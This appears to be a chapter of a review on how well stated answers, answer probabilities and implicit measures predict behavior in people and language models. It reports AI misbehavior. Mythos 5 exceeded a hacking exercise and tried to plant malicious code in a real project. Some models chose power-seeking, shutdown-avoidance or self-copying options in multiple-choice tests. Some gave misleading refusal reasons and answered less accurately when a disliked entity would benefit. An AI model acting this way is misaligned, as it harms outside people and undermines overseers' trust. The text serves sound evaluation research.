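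The average correlation of .37 is probably too high. Kurdi and colleagues chose most of these requirements because they were associated with higher correlations in the same data, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. They also acknowledge that a study may present prediction as its main purpose because it found a strong correlation. Their interval for the average runs from .18 to .54. New studies designed to meet these requirements would be a better test than further selection among old ones.

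Oswald and colleagues found that almost none of the self-reports matched the behavior they were used to predict. For instance, some studies of judgments of guilt had asked people about their general feelings toward a group or their beliefs about its economic position. Two earlier meta-analyses of explicit prejudice measures had found average correlations with behavior of .24 and .26, about twice the .12 for race in 2009. If the self-reports had predicted behavior that well, the IAT would not have outperformed them on any of the nine topics. Its advantage on race may therefore be due as much to poor questionnaires as to the test itself.

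### Do small correlations matter?

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argue that even the lower estimates are large enough to matter to society. An effect too small to notice in one decision can add up across many people, or across repeated decisions about the same person.

They illustrate the first possibility with police stops in New York City. Official data from 76 precincts showed that police stopped a larger share of Black residents than of White residents, by 38% on average. If officers' IAT scores correlated at .148 with this disparity, a force whose officers all scored one standard deviation below average would have a Black–White gap almost 10,000 stops a year smaller (5.7% of all stops) than one whose officers all scored one standard deviation above average.

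For repeated decisions, suppose that members of one group pass each of a series of hurdles with probability $p_1$, and members of another with probability $p_2$. After $k$ hurdles, the gap between the shares who have passed them all is

$$p_1^k - p_2^k$$

If members of one group have a 99% chance of clearing each hurdle and members of another have a 98% chance, the gap between the shares still in the running is one percentage point after one hurdle and 17.4 points after 25. The correlation between group and outcome at each hurdle is only .041.

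They also cite a medical trial in which aspirin reduced the share of male doctors who had a heart attack from 2.16% to 1.27%. The correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was just .035, but the benefit was clear enough for the researchers to stop the trial early. The same reduction among the 46 million American men aged 50 or older would prevent about 420,000 heart attacks in five years.

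In *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2015) reply that all the meta-analyses support the same main conclusion, that IAT scores predict discrimination poorly and explain at most a small part of its variance. In their subtitle, they describe the effects as "of unknown societal significance."

Part of the problem is that a correlation between a test and behavior does not show that whatever the test measures causes the behavior, as the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues on the blog Replication Index. The aspirin trial assigned pills at random, so it could show that aspirin prevented heart attacks. The police example assumes that a correlation found mostly in laboratories holds on the street and that lowering officers' scores would change whom they stop.

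Some of the examples also mix up two correlations. Under the "four-fifths rule," American courts may consider a hiring process discriminatory if one group succeeds less than 80% as often as another. When half of all applicants succeed and the groups are equal in size, the threshold corresponds to success rates of 44% and 56%, or a correlation of .11. Greenwald and colleagues use this figure to argue that effects like the IAT's are large enough to matter in law. But the .11 is the correlation between an applicant's group and the outcome, whereas the IAT's predictive validity is the correlation between a manager's score and that manager's behavior. If all managers discriminated equally and severely, the first correlation would be high and the second would be zero, because the managers would not differ in behavior.

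Kurdi and colleagues make a similar mistake about 5.7 million job openings, each with an equally qualified man and woman applying. They calculate that a correlation of .10 between implicit gender bias and hiring decisions would give men 3.36 million of the jobs. The correlation alone doesn't imply this, because it could also occur if employers overall hired equal numbers of men and women. In that case, the more biased half of employers would choose the man about 54% of the time and the less biased half about 46%.

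To estimate a total from a correlation, we would also need to know how someone with a neutral score behaves, and we can't reliably infer that from average scores. Replication Index's *Anti-Black Bias on the IAT predicts Pro-Black Bias in Behavior* (2019) discusses two articles reporting that participants favored Black people when deciding whom to accept or reject.

Both sides could be right about different uses of the test, because a weak predictor may provide important information about a whole police force but very little about one officer. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek warn against using the IAT to identify individuals who are likely to discriminate, because its retest reliability is modest and its correlations are small. By their method, a predictor with a correlation of .30 correctly places 62% of people in the upper or lower half on the outcome, compared with 50% by guessing. With a correlation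 of .10, it places 54% correctly.

### What a second measure adds

Incremental validity is how much a measure improves prediction once another measure is known. An evaluator who already has one measure can use it to decide whether a second is worth collecting. The second measure's correlation with behavior isn't enough to decide this, because the two measures may contain much of the same information.

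Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the correlations of the two measures with behavior, and $r_{12}$ their correlation with each other. The share of variation in behavior that they explain together is

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2}$$

If the correlations with behavior are .30 and .25, and the measures correlate at .60, then

$$R^2 = \frac{0.0900 + 0.0625 - 0.0900}{0.64} = 0.0977$$

The first measure alone explains 9.0% of the variation, and adding the second raises this to about 9.8%. The second would explain 6.25% by itself, but most of that overlaps with the first. If the two measures were uncorrelated, they would explain 15.25% together. A second measure that had a correlation of .18 with the outcome would add nothing, because its overlap with the first would be enough to produce that correlation (.30 × .60 = .18).

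On race, the IAT and self-reports correlated weakly with each other and with behavior. In the 2013 data, the average correlations with behavior were .15 for the IAT and .10 for self-reports, and the two measures correlated at .14. By the same formula, they jointly explain 2.9% of the variation in behavior. That is 1.9 percentage points more than self-reports explain alone and 0.6 more than the IAT explains alone.

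A second measure can improve the prediction of behavior, which is called incremental validity, even when it captures the same attitude as the first. Suppose a single attitude has a true correlation of .5 with behavior, and two measures of it each have a reliability of .6, with independent errors. Each measure then correlates at .39 with behavior and explains 15% of the variation. Together they explain 18.75% because combining them cancels some of the error, an improvement that asking the same question twice could also produce.

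Kurdi and colleagues accounted for unreliable measurement by using structural equation modeling to estimate the relations between the underlying attitudes. The unique contribution was .14 for implicit measures and .11 for explicit ones, in standard deviations of behavior per standard deviation of the attitude. These estimates are too close to show which type predicts behavior better. They are also uncertain, because only 20% of the implicit measures and 33% of the explicit ones came with the necessary reliability figures, and the researchers had to fill in the rest statistically. The estimates also don't measure how much an actual, error-prone score would add to a forecast.

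### Spontaneous and deliberate behavior

People can correct a biased first reaction if they have the time and the motivation. Many psychologists therefore expected automatic associations to show up in spontaneous behavior, such as posture, facial expressions and split-second responses, and stated attitudes to guide deliberate choices. If they are right, implicit measures should be better at predicting spontaneous behavior, and explicit measures at predicting deliberate behavior.

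Oswald and colleagues tested this with the 2013 data. The first two rows of the table show the more spontaneous behaviors.

| Criterion | IAT | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Body language and other subtle behavior | .07 | .04 |
| Response times on other tasks | .19 | .22 |
| Words and choices when dealing with people | .14 | .19 |
| Judgments about people | .13 | .11 |
| Preferences for policies and candidates | .13 | .16 |

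The results show little sign of the expected pattern. The IAT's correlation with body language was indistinguishable from zero, though it was expected to do best there. The figures for response times come from only five samples for the IAT and four for self-reports, too few to confirm or rule out the pattern.

Kurdi and colleagues had coders rate how far people could control each behavior. The predicted correlation between self-reports and behavior rose from .01 at the 10th percentile of controllability to .16 at the 90th, while the IAT's correlation stayed at about .10. Ratings from a coder who didn't know the studies' results led to the same conclusion. The 2009 meta-analysis had also found that controllability made no difference to the IAT's correlation with behavior.

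These results support half of the theory. Self-reports predict deliberate behavior better than spontaneous behavior, so the IAT can predict better than self-reports when people have little control over what they do. But the IAT does not become more accurate as behavior becomes more spontaneous. Kurdi and colleagues found some of its high correlations in deliberate matters such as voting, career plans and intentions to take mathematics classes.

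Even the supported half may partly reflect how researchers measured behavior. They often measured deliberate behavior with questions much like those in the self-report, and people who answer one rating scale in a certain way may answer another similarly. Self-reports had their highest average, .45, for judgments about groups, which are hard to separate from the attitudes that the self-reports measured. Self-reports usually had less in common with the measures of spontaneous behavior.

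If the theory applies to language models, answer probabilities should predict quick replies, and stated answers should predict actions taken after reasoning. Evaluators would have to test this, because the human evidence only partly supports such a pattern.

### Requirements for comparing two predictors

A fair comparison tests both measures on the same behavior in the same cases. In the 2009 meta-analysis, the IAT's average came from 184 samples and the self-report average from only 156 of them. The 2018 meta-analysis had 253 independent results for the IAT and 160 for self-reports. Such averages can differ because some studies left out one measure. An evaluator of language models should therefore collect both the stated answer and the answer probabilities for every prompt and compare them with the same later actions, chosen before seeing which measure predicts them better.

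The measures should also be equally specific, so the evaluator should take both readouts from the same question.

A poorly measured criterion brings the two correlations closer together. If the .30 and .25 in the earlier example assumed a perfectly reliable criterion, a reliability of .5 would lower them to .21 and .18. The ranking stays the same, but the smaller gap is harder to detect. An evaluator who records one sampled action per prompt may therefore need to sample several.

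Finally, both measures belong in one statistical model that accounts for how reliable each one is, because separate correlations can't show whether the weaker measure adds anything new. An 80% chance of detecting the small gain from 9.0% to 9.8% requires about 925 independent observations, far more than the 8 to 25 language models in the studies by Song, Kocielnik, Contreras and their colleagues. Testing one language model on thousands of prompts could supply enough observations, but the results would show which prompts lead it to act in a certain way, not which models are most likely to do so.

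## How well stated answers predict what models do

Stated answers predict behavior better when researchers compare one model's choices on many topics than when they compare many models on the same trait. Slama and colleagues found correlations of .94 to .98 between the entities a model prefers and the ones it tells users to donate to. Contreras found an average correlation of only .09 between how 25 models describe themselves and how people rate their writing. The two studies also differ in how closely the question resembles the action, which strongly affects how well stated answers predict behavior.

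### Five models and 72 entities

Slama and colleagues chose 72 possible recipients of donations, doing many kinds of work, and asked five unnamed frontier models which of two they preferred. They used all 2,556 pairs and asked about each pair five times, so every entity appeared in 355 choices. They then calculated Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. An entity gains points when a model chooses it, and gains more if it beats a highly rated one. On the usual chess scale, the probability that entity $i$ beats entity $j$ is

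$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. This is the softmax for two options with the utilities on a different scale, so the ratings show how strongly a model prefers one entity to another, as well as their order.

The researchers compared these ratings with the models' responses to several other kinds of queries, each run separately. The models ranked 36 of the entities directly, and advised a user which of two entities to donate to and how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities. They also answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from BoolQ, a reading test, after a user told them that correct answers would win money for a named entity. When a model refused, the researchers repeated the query up to 100 times and counted the attempts.

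| Result compared with the preference ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Direct ranking | .91 to .92 |
| Advice on which of two entities to support | .94 to .98 |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 | .80 to .91 |
| Refusals to give donation advice | .57 to .83 |
| Refusals on the reading test | .69, .23 and −.54 (two models never refused) |
| Accuracy on the reading test | .64 and .55 in two models, −.24 in one, no clear relation in two |

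A positive figure means that a model favored the entities it preferred, by recommending them more, refusing less often or answering more accurately. All five models did this when giving donation advice. On the reading test, one model did the opposite, refusing more often and answering slightly less accurately when the money would go to an entity it preferred.

One model's preferences had a correlation of .64 with its accuracy, but the differences in accuracy were too small for most users to notice. The model answered about 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred ones. The rank correlation is high because these small differences were fairly consistent across the 72 entities.

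Slama and colleagues also looked for an effect on longer tasks in which the models could use tools. They used 53 research-style questions from GAIA and 16 hacking puzzles from Cybench, and told the models that success would benefit one of their five most preferred or five least preferred entities. They found no significant difference in either set, but the test could easily have missed a small effect. Each model made 1,325 attempts at the GAIA tasks for its most preferred entities and 1,325 for its least preferred. If we assume, for illustration, that it solved 70% of them and that the attempts were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, three times the 0.6-point difference on the reading test.

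The reasons models gave for refusing did not reliably reflect their preferences. On the reading test, when the money would go to an entity it liked less, one model was more likely to object that answering would be cheating. Only the recipient changed between requests, so a concern about cheating can't explain the difference.

### Does giving advice just repeat the preference?

The preference question asks which of two entities the model prefers, and the advice question asks which one the user should support. A model may treat these as almost the same question. If so, a correlation of .98 mostly shows that the model answers consistently when the wording changes.

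The other results partly support this explanation. Advice about pairs matched the preference ratings better than the models' direct rankings did, although the direct rankings covered fewer entities and came from far fewer answers. The correlation was somewhat lower when the models gave advice on dividing a sum of money instead, and lower still for refusals. On the reading test, which didn't ask the model to compare entities, the relation was inconsistent.

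Refusals allow a more direct test because Slama and colleagues counted them in both settings. All five models refused more often for entities they liked less when they had to choose between entities. When they had to answer a question about a passage, only three models ever refused, and only one of those clearly showed the same pattern. Since the action was the same in both settings, how well stated answers predict refusals seems to depend on whether the task calls for a judgment about the entities.

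Refusing to answer differs from stating a preference, so similar wording can't fully explain the correlations of .57 to .83. The preference may influence the refusal, or some entities may be controversial, which would make a model both rank them low and avoid discussing them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured correlations without trying to change the preferences.

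The results on the reading test may also be weak because its questions have correct answers and developers train models to be helpful whoever benefits, which left preferences little room to affect the outcome. An experiment could separate this explanation from the effect of resemblance by asking models to write a fundraising letter for each entity, a task that has no single correct answer and doesn't involve choosing between entities. People who don't know the models' preferences would then rate the letters.

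Even if a model's advice largely repeats its stated preference, the result is useful. People ask chatbots which charity to support, and an evaluator can predict the answers just by asking the model what it prefers.

However, the result does not favor stated answers over answer probabilities. The researchers sampled forced choices at a temperature of 1 and kept reasoning to a minimum, so the probabilities after the same prompt would probably have predicted the advice about equally well.

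### Self-descriptions of 25 models

Contreras wrote a questionnaire for language models, because earlier failures might have come from asking models about human traits. Its items cover habits such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

To measure behavior, Contreras sent each model 20 ordinary user requests that invited these habits without requiring them, and collected five replies to each, or 2,500 in all. Three AI models rated the replies, but none rated replies from its own developer's models. In addition, 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and the .09 comes from these human ratings.

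| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Models' self-reports of guardedness had a correlation of −.14 with human ratings. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain this poor result, because their reliability was .62, so a perfect self-report could have reached a correlation of nearly .8. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

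Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 is fairly good, because the human ratings had a reliability of only .31, which limits the correlation to about .56. But the result is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that confirming it would take about 50 models. Models that described themselves as more verbose did not clearly write longer replies. Their self-descriptions correlated at .12 with word count and at .35 with the number of unrequested offers of further help.

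Self-reports of responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, had a correlation of .53 with AI ratings but only .18 with human ratings. An evaluator who relied on AI ratings might therefore have reached a different conclusion about this trait. The difference between the correlations was statistically significant (p = .04), but Contreras tested five traits without correcting for the number of tests, so it may be due to chance. Until someone repeats the comparison, AI ratings alone are weak evidence that a self-report is accurate.

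Token probabilities were available for seven of the models. For these, Contreras compared the average written answer over 30 runs with the average implied by the probabilities, and the two correlated at .999. An evaluator who used the probabilities would therefore have obtained nearly the same questionnaire scores, and those scores would have predicted behavior about as badly.

Slama and Contreras tried to predict different things. Slama and colleagues compared entities within each model, so a high correlation means we can tell which charities that model will recommend. Contreras compared models with one another, so a high correlation would have meant we could tell which model is most cautious. A model could describe its own priorities accurately and still misjudge how it compares with other models. Contreras's question was also broader. Asking which of two charities a model prefers is close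 to asking which it would recommend, whereas a general tendency to be cautious could show up in many ways, and 20 requests capture only some of them.

### What a missed diagnosis costs

Models can answer even specific questions inaccurately. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the priorities that models report in medical decisions with the priorities implied by their choices. They gave models information about a patient and asked them to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

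A choice alone doesn't reveal what a model cares about. A model that rules out a disease may consider a missed diagnosis unimportant, or it may think the disease is very unlikely. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked separately for the probability $p$ that the patient had the disease. If a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$, a missed disease costs $c_{FN}$, and deferring costs $c_{\text{defer}}$, the expected costs are

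$$L_{\text{diagnose}}=(1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad L_{\text{rule out}}=p\,c_{FN}, \qquad L_{\text{defer}}=c_{\text{defer}}$$

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for deferring. A model that minimizes the expected penalty will rule out the disease when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnose it when the probability is above 50%, and defer in between.

The researchers used McFadden's conditional logit model, with negative expected costs as the utilities, to find the costs that made the observed decisions most likely. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, because multiplying all the costs and the random part of the choice by the same number does not change which choices the model predicts.

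They also asked each model what costs it would use, once for the type of decision in general and once for particular patients. The table shows how often each set of costs led to the decision the model made.

| Model | General self-report | Self-report for the case | Costs inferred from choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
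| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The inferred costs matched more decisions than the self-reports did for every model, though for Llama 4 the advantage over the case-specific self-report was less than one percentage point. Asking about a particular patient barely improved the match, which averaged about 45% for both kinds of self-report. The questions about a particular patient still asked for abstract weights. Asking whether the model would defer in that case would have corresponded more closely to the behavior.

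The comparison gives the inferred costs an advantage, because Yamin and colleagues appear to have tested them on the same decisions they used to estimate them. In some settings the models almost always deferred, so a low estimated cost of deferring would match most decisions, but always predicting "defer" would do just as well. The results are good evidence that the self-reported costs were wrong, but weaker evidence that the inferred costs represent the models' priorities.

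A better test of the inferred costs is to use them to predict decisions after the prompt changes. Yamin and colleagues used them to predict how much a model's decisions would improve if they told it which costs to apply. Across models and cases, the predictions correlated with the actual improvement at .56. When they instead gave the model the correct probability of disease, the correlation was −.26. Giving the models a probability made them less inclined to defer, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The inferred costs therefore describe how a model decides with a certain kind of prompt and may not apply to others.

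### Allowing "it depends"

Yamin and colleagues let models defer, but many other studies require them to choose between two options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this requirement affects agreement between stated and revealed preferences in 24 models.

In one study, researchers compared models' stated and revealed preferences among 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To measure stated preferences, they asked models which of two values mattered more. To measure revealed preferences, they presented 3,000 moral dilemmas and recorded which values the models' chosen actions favored. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two orderings. In some versions, models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends," and the researchers left those answers out of the rankings.

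When the questions about values and the dilemmas were both forced choices, agreement varied widely from model to model. When only the questions about values allowed neutral answers, agreement rose considerably. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about .2 to about .7. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

Mahajan and colleagues think the improvement comes from removing weak preferences. Suppose the probability that a model chooses truthfulness is 52% against privacy and 98% against creativity. The researchers used deterministic decoding, so forced choices would count both as equal wins for truthfulness. If the model can answer "Depends," it may do so when choosing between truthfulness and privacy, which leaves only the strong preference in the ranking. An evaluator with access to the answer probabilities could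 distinguish the two preferences without changing the question.

When a model answers many dilemmas neutrally, too few choices may remain to rank its values. Some small Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma. In such cases, the model may have expressed hardly any preference, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that it contradicted its stated values.

Which version is appropriate depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. A chatbot giving advice can say that the answer depends on the circumstances, but a software agent often has to do one thing or the other. Forced choices in the dilemmas are therefore more realistic for an agent, and the best predictor seems to be a stated ranking from which the model could omit its weak preferences. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models showed closer agreement between this ranking and their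 choices in the dilemmas, with a rank correlation of .58. This pattern did not appear when the stated preferences were forced choices too.

Putting a model's stated ranking in its system prompt did not reliably make the model follow it. When Mahajan and colleagues did this before presenting the dilemmas, agreement between the ranking and the model's choices improved slightly for a few models but fell for many others, including all the Claude models.

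These findings affect how we should interpret *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025). The paper compares GPT-4.1's and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers to 23 questions about general principles, each asked in ten wordings, with the models' choices in concrete situations. GPT-4.1, for instance, agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. It would steer a car away from five pedestrians if this killed one other person, but not if it killed two.

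Gu and colleagues measured inconsistency as the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle in general and how often it followed that principle in context. The difference averaged .37 for GPT-4.1 and .36 for Gemini, where 0 would mean identical rates and 1 a complete reversal. Some difference would occur by chance. If a model chose each principle half the time in both settings, two sets of ten independent answers would differ by about .18 on average.

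Gu and colleagues' general questions required models to choose a principle, even if they had no clear view. If Mahajan and colleagues are right, these weak preferences could explain some of the apparent inconsistency. We can't tell how much, because the two studies used different questions. Gu and colleagues also excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions despite the instructions. They suspect that its training taught it to avoid committing to principles. It may instead have had no general preference, in which case its choices in context would not contradict one.

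Some of the general questions also matched the situations poorly. One asked whether people value attractiveness over financial success in a partner. When the model then had to choose a partner, it chose the more attractive one when playing Peter and the better-paid one when playing Kate. These choices suggest a gender stereotype, but they are compatible with almost any belief about what people in general prefer.

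### From choice tests to games

So far, most of the failures have involved questions more abstract than the behavior. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts compared two kinds of concrete choice in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026). They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B 15 choice tests, most adapted from experiments with people, in which a model might divide money or give up some of it to help the environment. The models also played three games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner.

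Abels and colleagues described the preferences in both settings with the same utility function. Apart from a constant factor, it is

$$U = \theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_aY\right]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E$$

where $X$ is the model's own payoff, $Y$ is the partner's and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The weights $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ show how much the model cares about money, inequality and the environment. Altruism, $\theta_a$, is the share of its concern about money that goes to the partner. The researchers estimated these weights together with habits that can also affect choices, such as repeating the previous move or ignoring later rounds. Otherwise, they might have mistaken poor planning for selfishness.

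In the choice tests, altruism was about .5 for all three models, meaning they gave the partner's money as much weight as their own. In the games, altruism was close to zero, and the models also gave less weight to the environment.

A public goods game shows why this matters. Each player decides how many tokens to contribute, and each contributed token returns $m_{\text{int}}$ to the contributor and $m_{\text{ext}}$ to the partner. In the last round, ignoring inequality and the environment, contributing one more token changes the model's utility in proportion to

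$$(1-\theta_a)(m_{\text{int}}-1)+\theta_a m_{\text{ext}}$$

If a token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, the net value of contributing it is +0.2 when altruism is 0.5 and −0.4 when altruism is zero. The choice tests therefore predict that the model will contribute everything, while the preferences inferred from the games predict that it will contribute nothing.

Abels and colleagues compared the choice tests' predictions with what models did in final rounds, where planning ahead can't affect the decision. In all three games, every model earned more for itself than the choice tests predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the money.

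Preferences inferred from one game were more useful for predicting another. The researchers told models to adopt various priorities, such as caring only about the environment, then used estimates from one game to predict choices in a different one. In most comparisons, these predictions were at least as accurate as those of a benchmark that assumed the models would follow their assigned priorities perfectly. The exceptions included models told to care only about the environment, which gave it an average weight of .95 in the choice tests and .99 in a game about avoiding a collective loss, but only .42 in a game about sharing a limited resource.

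The choice tests did not predict behavior in the games, even though both required models to choose between options with stated payoffs, so resemblance can't fully explain when one predicts the other. Something about playing a game seems to have made the models favor their own payoff, perhaps the presence of a partner who responds, or just wording that the models associate with trying to win. Abels and colleagues described each game in only one way, so their experiment can't show which.

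### Recognizing harm and causing it

A security incident shows how far a model's actions can differ from its judgment of them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an outside software project. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

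In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and also asked the model about it directly. Mythos 5 often carried out the attack in situations where, when asked, it answered that the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the problem was more pronounced in Mythos 5.

During the task, the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, using arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid. The model may therefore have judged the harm correctly when asked directly, but failed to reach that judgment, or argued itself out of it, while working on the task. An evaluator who asked only whether the attack would be harmful would have learned that the model could recognize the harm, but might have wrongly concluded that it wouldn't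 attack.

However, the question was about harm, not what the model would do. Asking whether it would carry out the attack in exactly this situation would have matched the behavior more closely. Even then, the answer might not have predicted the behavior, since Kocielnik and colleagues found that specific intentions often stopped doing so once the question and the task were in separate conversations.

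## Answer probabilities as predictors, and direct comparisons with stated answers

Some behavior is too rare to show up in a few stated answers. Suppose a purchasing agent has a 2% chance of picking a fraudulent supplier whenever it places an order. An evaluator who asks it once which supplier it would choose will probably get the name of an honest one, and with greedy decoding the answer will be an honest one every time. But if the agent places 200 orders and the choices are independent, the probability of at least one fraudulent choice is

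$$1-(1-0.02)^{200}\approx 0.98$$

An evaluator who reads the 2% in the answer probabilities can see this coming.

The forecast assumes that the agent samples its choices at a temperature of 1. If it uses greedy decoding and its orders resemble the test question, it will never pick the fraudulent supplier. Counting stated answers can also reveal the problem, since 100 sampled answers have an 87% chance of including at least one fraudulent choice. Counting becomes impractical for much rarer outputs, such as a one-in-a-million reply, but an evaluator can still read the probability of any particular text directly.

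### Forecasting rare outputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to predict failures that a small test would miss. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled reply to it shows a given behavior. If $n$ queries have elicitation probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, and the model answers each query once, the probability that the behavior occurs at least once is

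$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

A few queries often account for most of this risk. Ten thousand queries that each have a probability of one in a million add up to a risk of about 1%, while a single query with a probability of 5% adds five times as much. The forecast therefore depends on how large the highest probabilities become as the number of queries grows.

Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large $n$,

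$$-\ln(-\ln p_n) = c + d\ln n$$

and estimate $c$ and $d$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, in which the largest values in many kinds of samples follow the Gumbel distribution, the same one that McFadden's choice model uses. It implies that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of $p_n$ by a constant factor. If one query in 100 exceeds a probability of $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-6}$, the factor is 3/4, and the forecast continues like this:

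| Number of queries | Probability that one query is expected to exceed |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |

To check the Gumbel method, the researchers used Claude models from 2024 and automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. They measured the probability of one specific harmful reply to each request, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were large, so the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumed that the logarithms of the probabilities followed a log-normal distribution, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the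 risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

A specific reply is only one of many ways to give harmful instructions, so Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a keyword that indicated harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability of such a reply would exceed 50%. These probabilities came from counting generated text, so the forecasting method doesn't require access to logits, although token probabilities greatly reduce the computation it needs.

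Another experiment tested behavior closer to what evaluators worry about. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the small test had made the bad choice the more likely one.

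These results show that probabilities from a small test can predict what happens in a larger test of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the type of query, and they note that multiple-choice answers might not reflect what a model does with an open-ended prompt. A developer can use their forecasts to estimate how often a model will pick a certain option when it answers a hundred times as many questions, but not to predict whether it will take the corresponding action when given tools and a task.

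### Bias scores that did not predict biased applications

Researchers tried to make that second kind of prediction long before chatbots became common. Many language programs then relied on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, applies the logic of the IAT to these lists, for example by checking whether women's names are closer to words about family and men's names to words about careers. WEAT is an intrinsic measure because it examines the model's own representations. An extrinsic measure looks for bias in an application, such as a program that detects hate speech.

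Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether the intrinsic score predicts the extrinsic one, which would let developers find a biased model before building anything with it. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), which covered several tasks and languages, they found positive correlations only in very restricted settings. In many cases the correlation was negative or absent. They advised researchers not to rely on WEAT to measure model bias.

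Measures based on probabilities also had trouble predicting what models do. One of them, CrowS-Pairs, compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotypical sentence and a less stereotypical version of it. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) trained five language models to predict people's occupations from their biographies and compared the bias in those predictions with several intrinsic scores. A variant of WEAT correlated strongly with that bias, while CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. With only five models, however, even a correlation of .85 could be due to chance.

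Later work suggests that the choice of test material explains part of the failure. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment in which an intrinsic measure had correlated strongly with several extrinsic ones from the same dataset. When the researchers took the intrinsic measure from a different dataset, it shared only 2.5% of its variation with the extrinsic measures.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reanalyzed Goldfarb-Tarrant's study after making both measures cover the same biases, by taking the words for WEAT from the test of the application. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference resolution, in which a program works out whom a pronoun refers to, but stayed close to zero for hate speech detection. Matching the measure to the behavior helped with coreference resolution, as Ajzen and Fishbein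 would expect, but it wasn't enough for hate speech detection. Even where the correlation was strong, embeddings with a WEAT score of zero produced a biased application.

Recent work hasn't restored confidence in these scores. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews the field and notes that intrinsic measures can disagree with one another, and that an intrinsic score can change without any change in an application's behavior. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, object that the negative findings concern measures taken directly from a model's representations. They think associations a model writes in response to prompts may do better.

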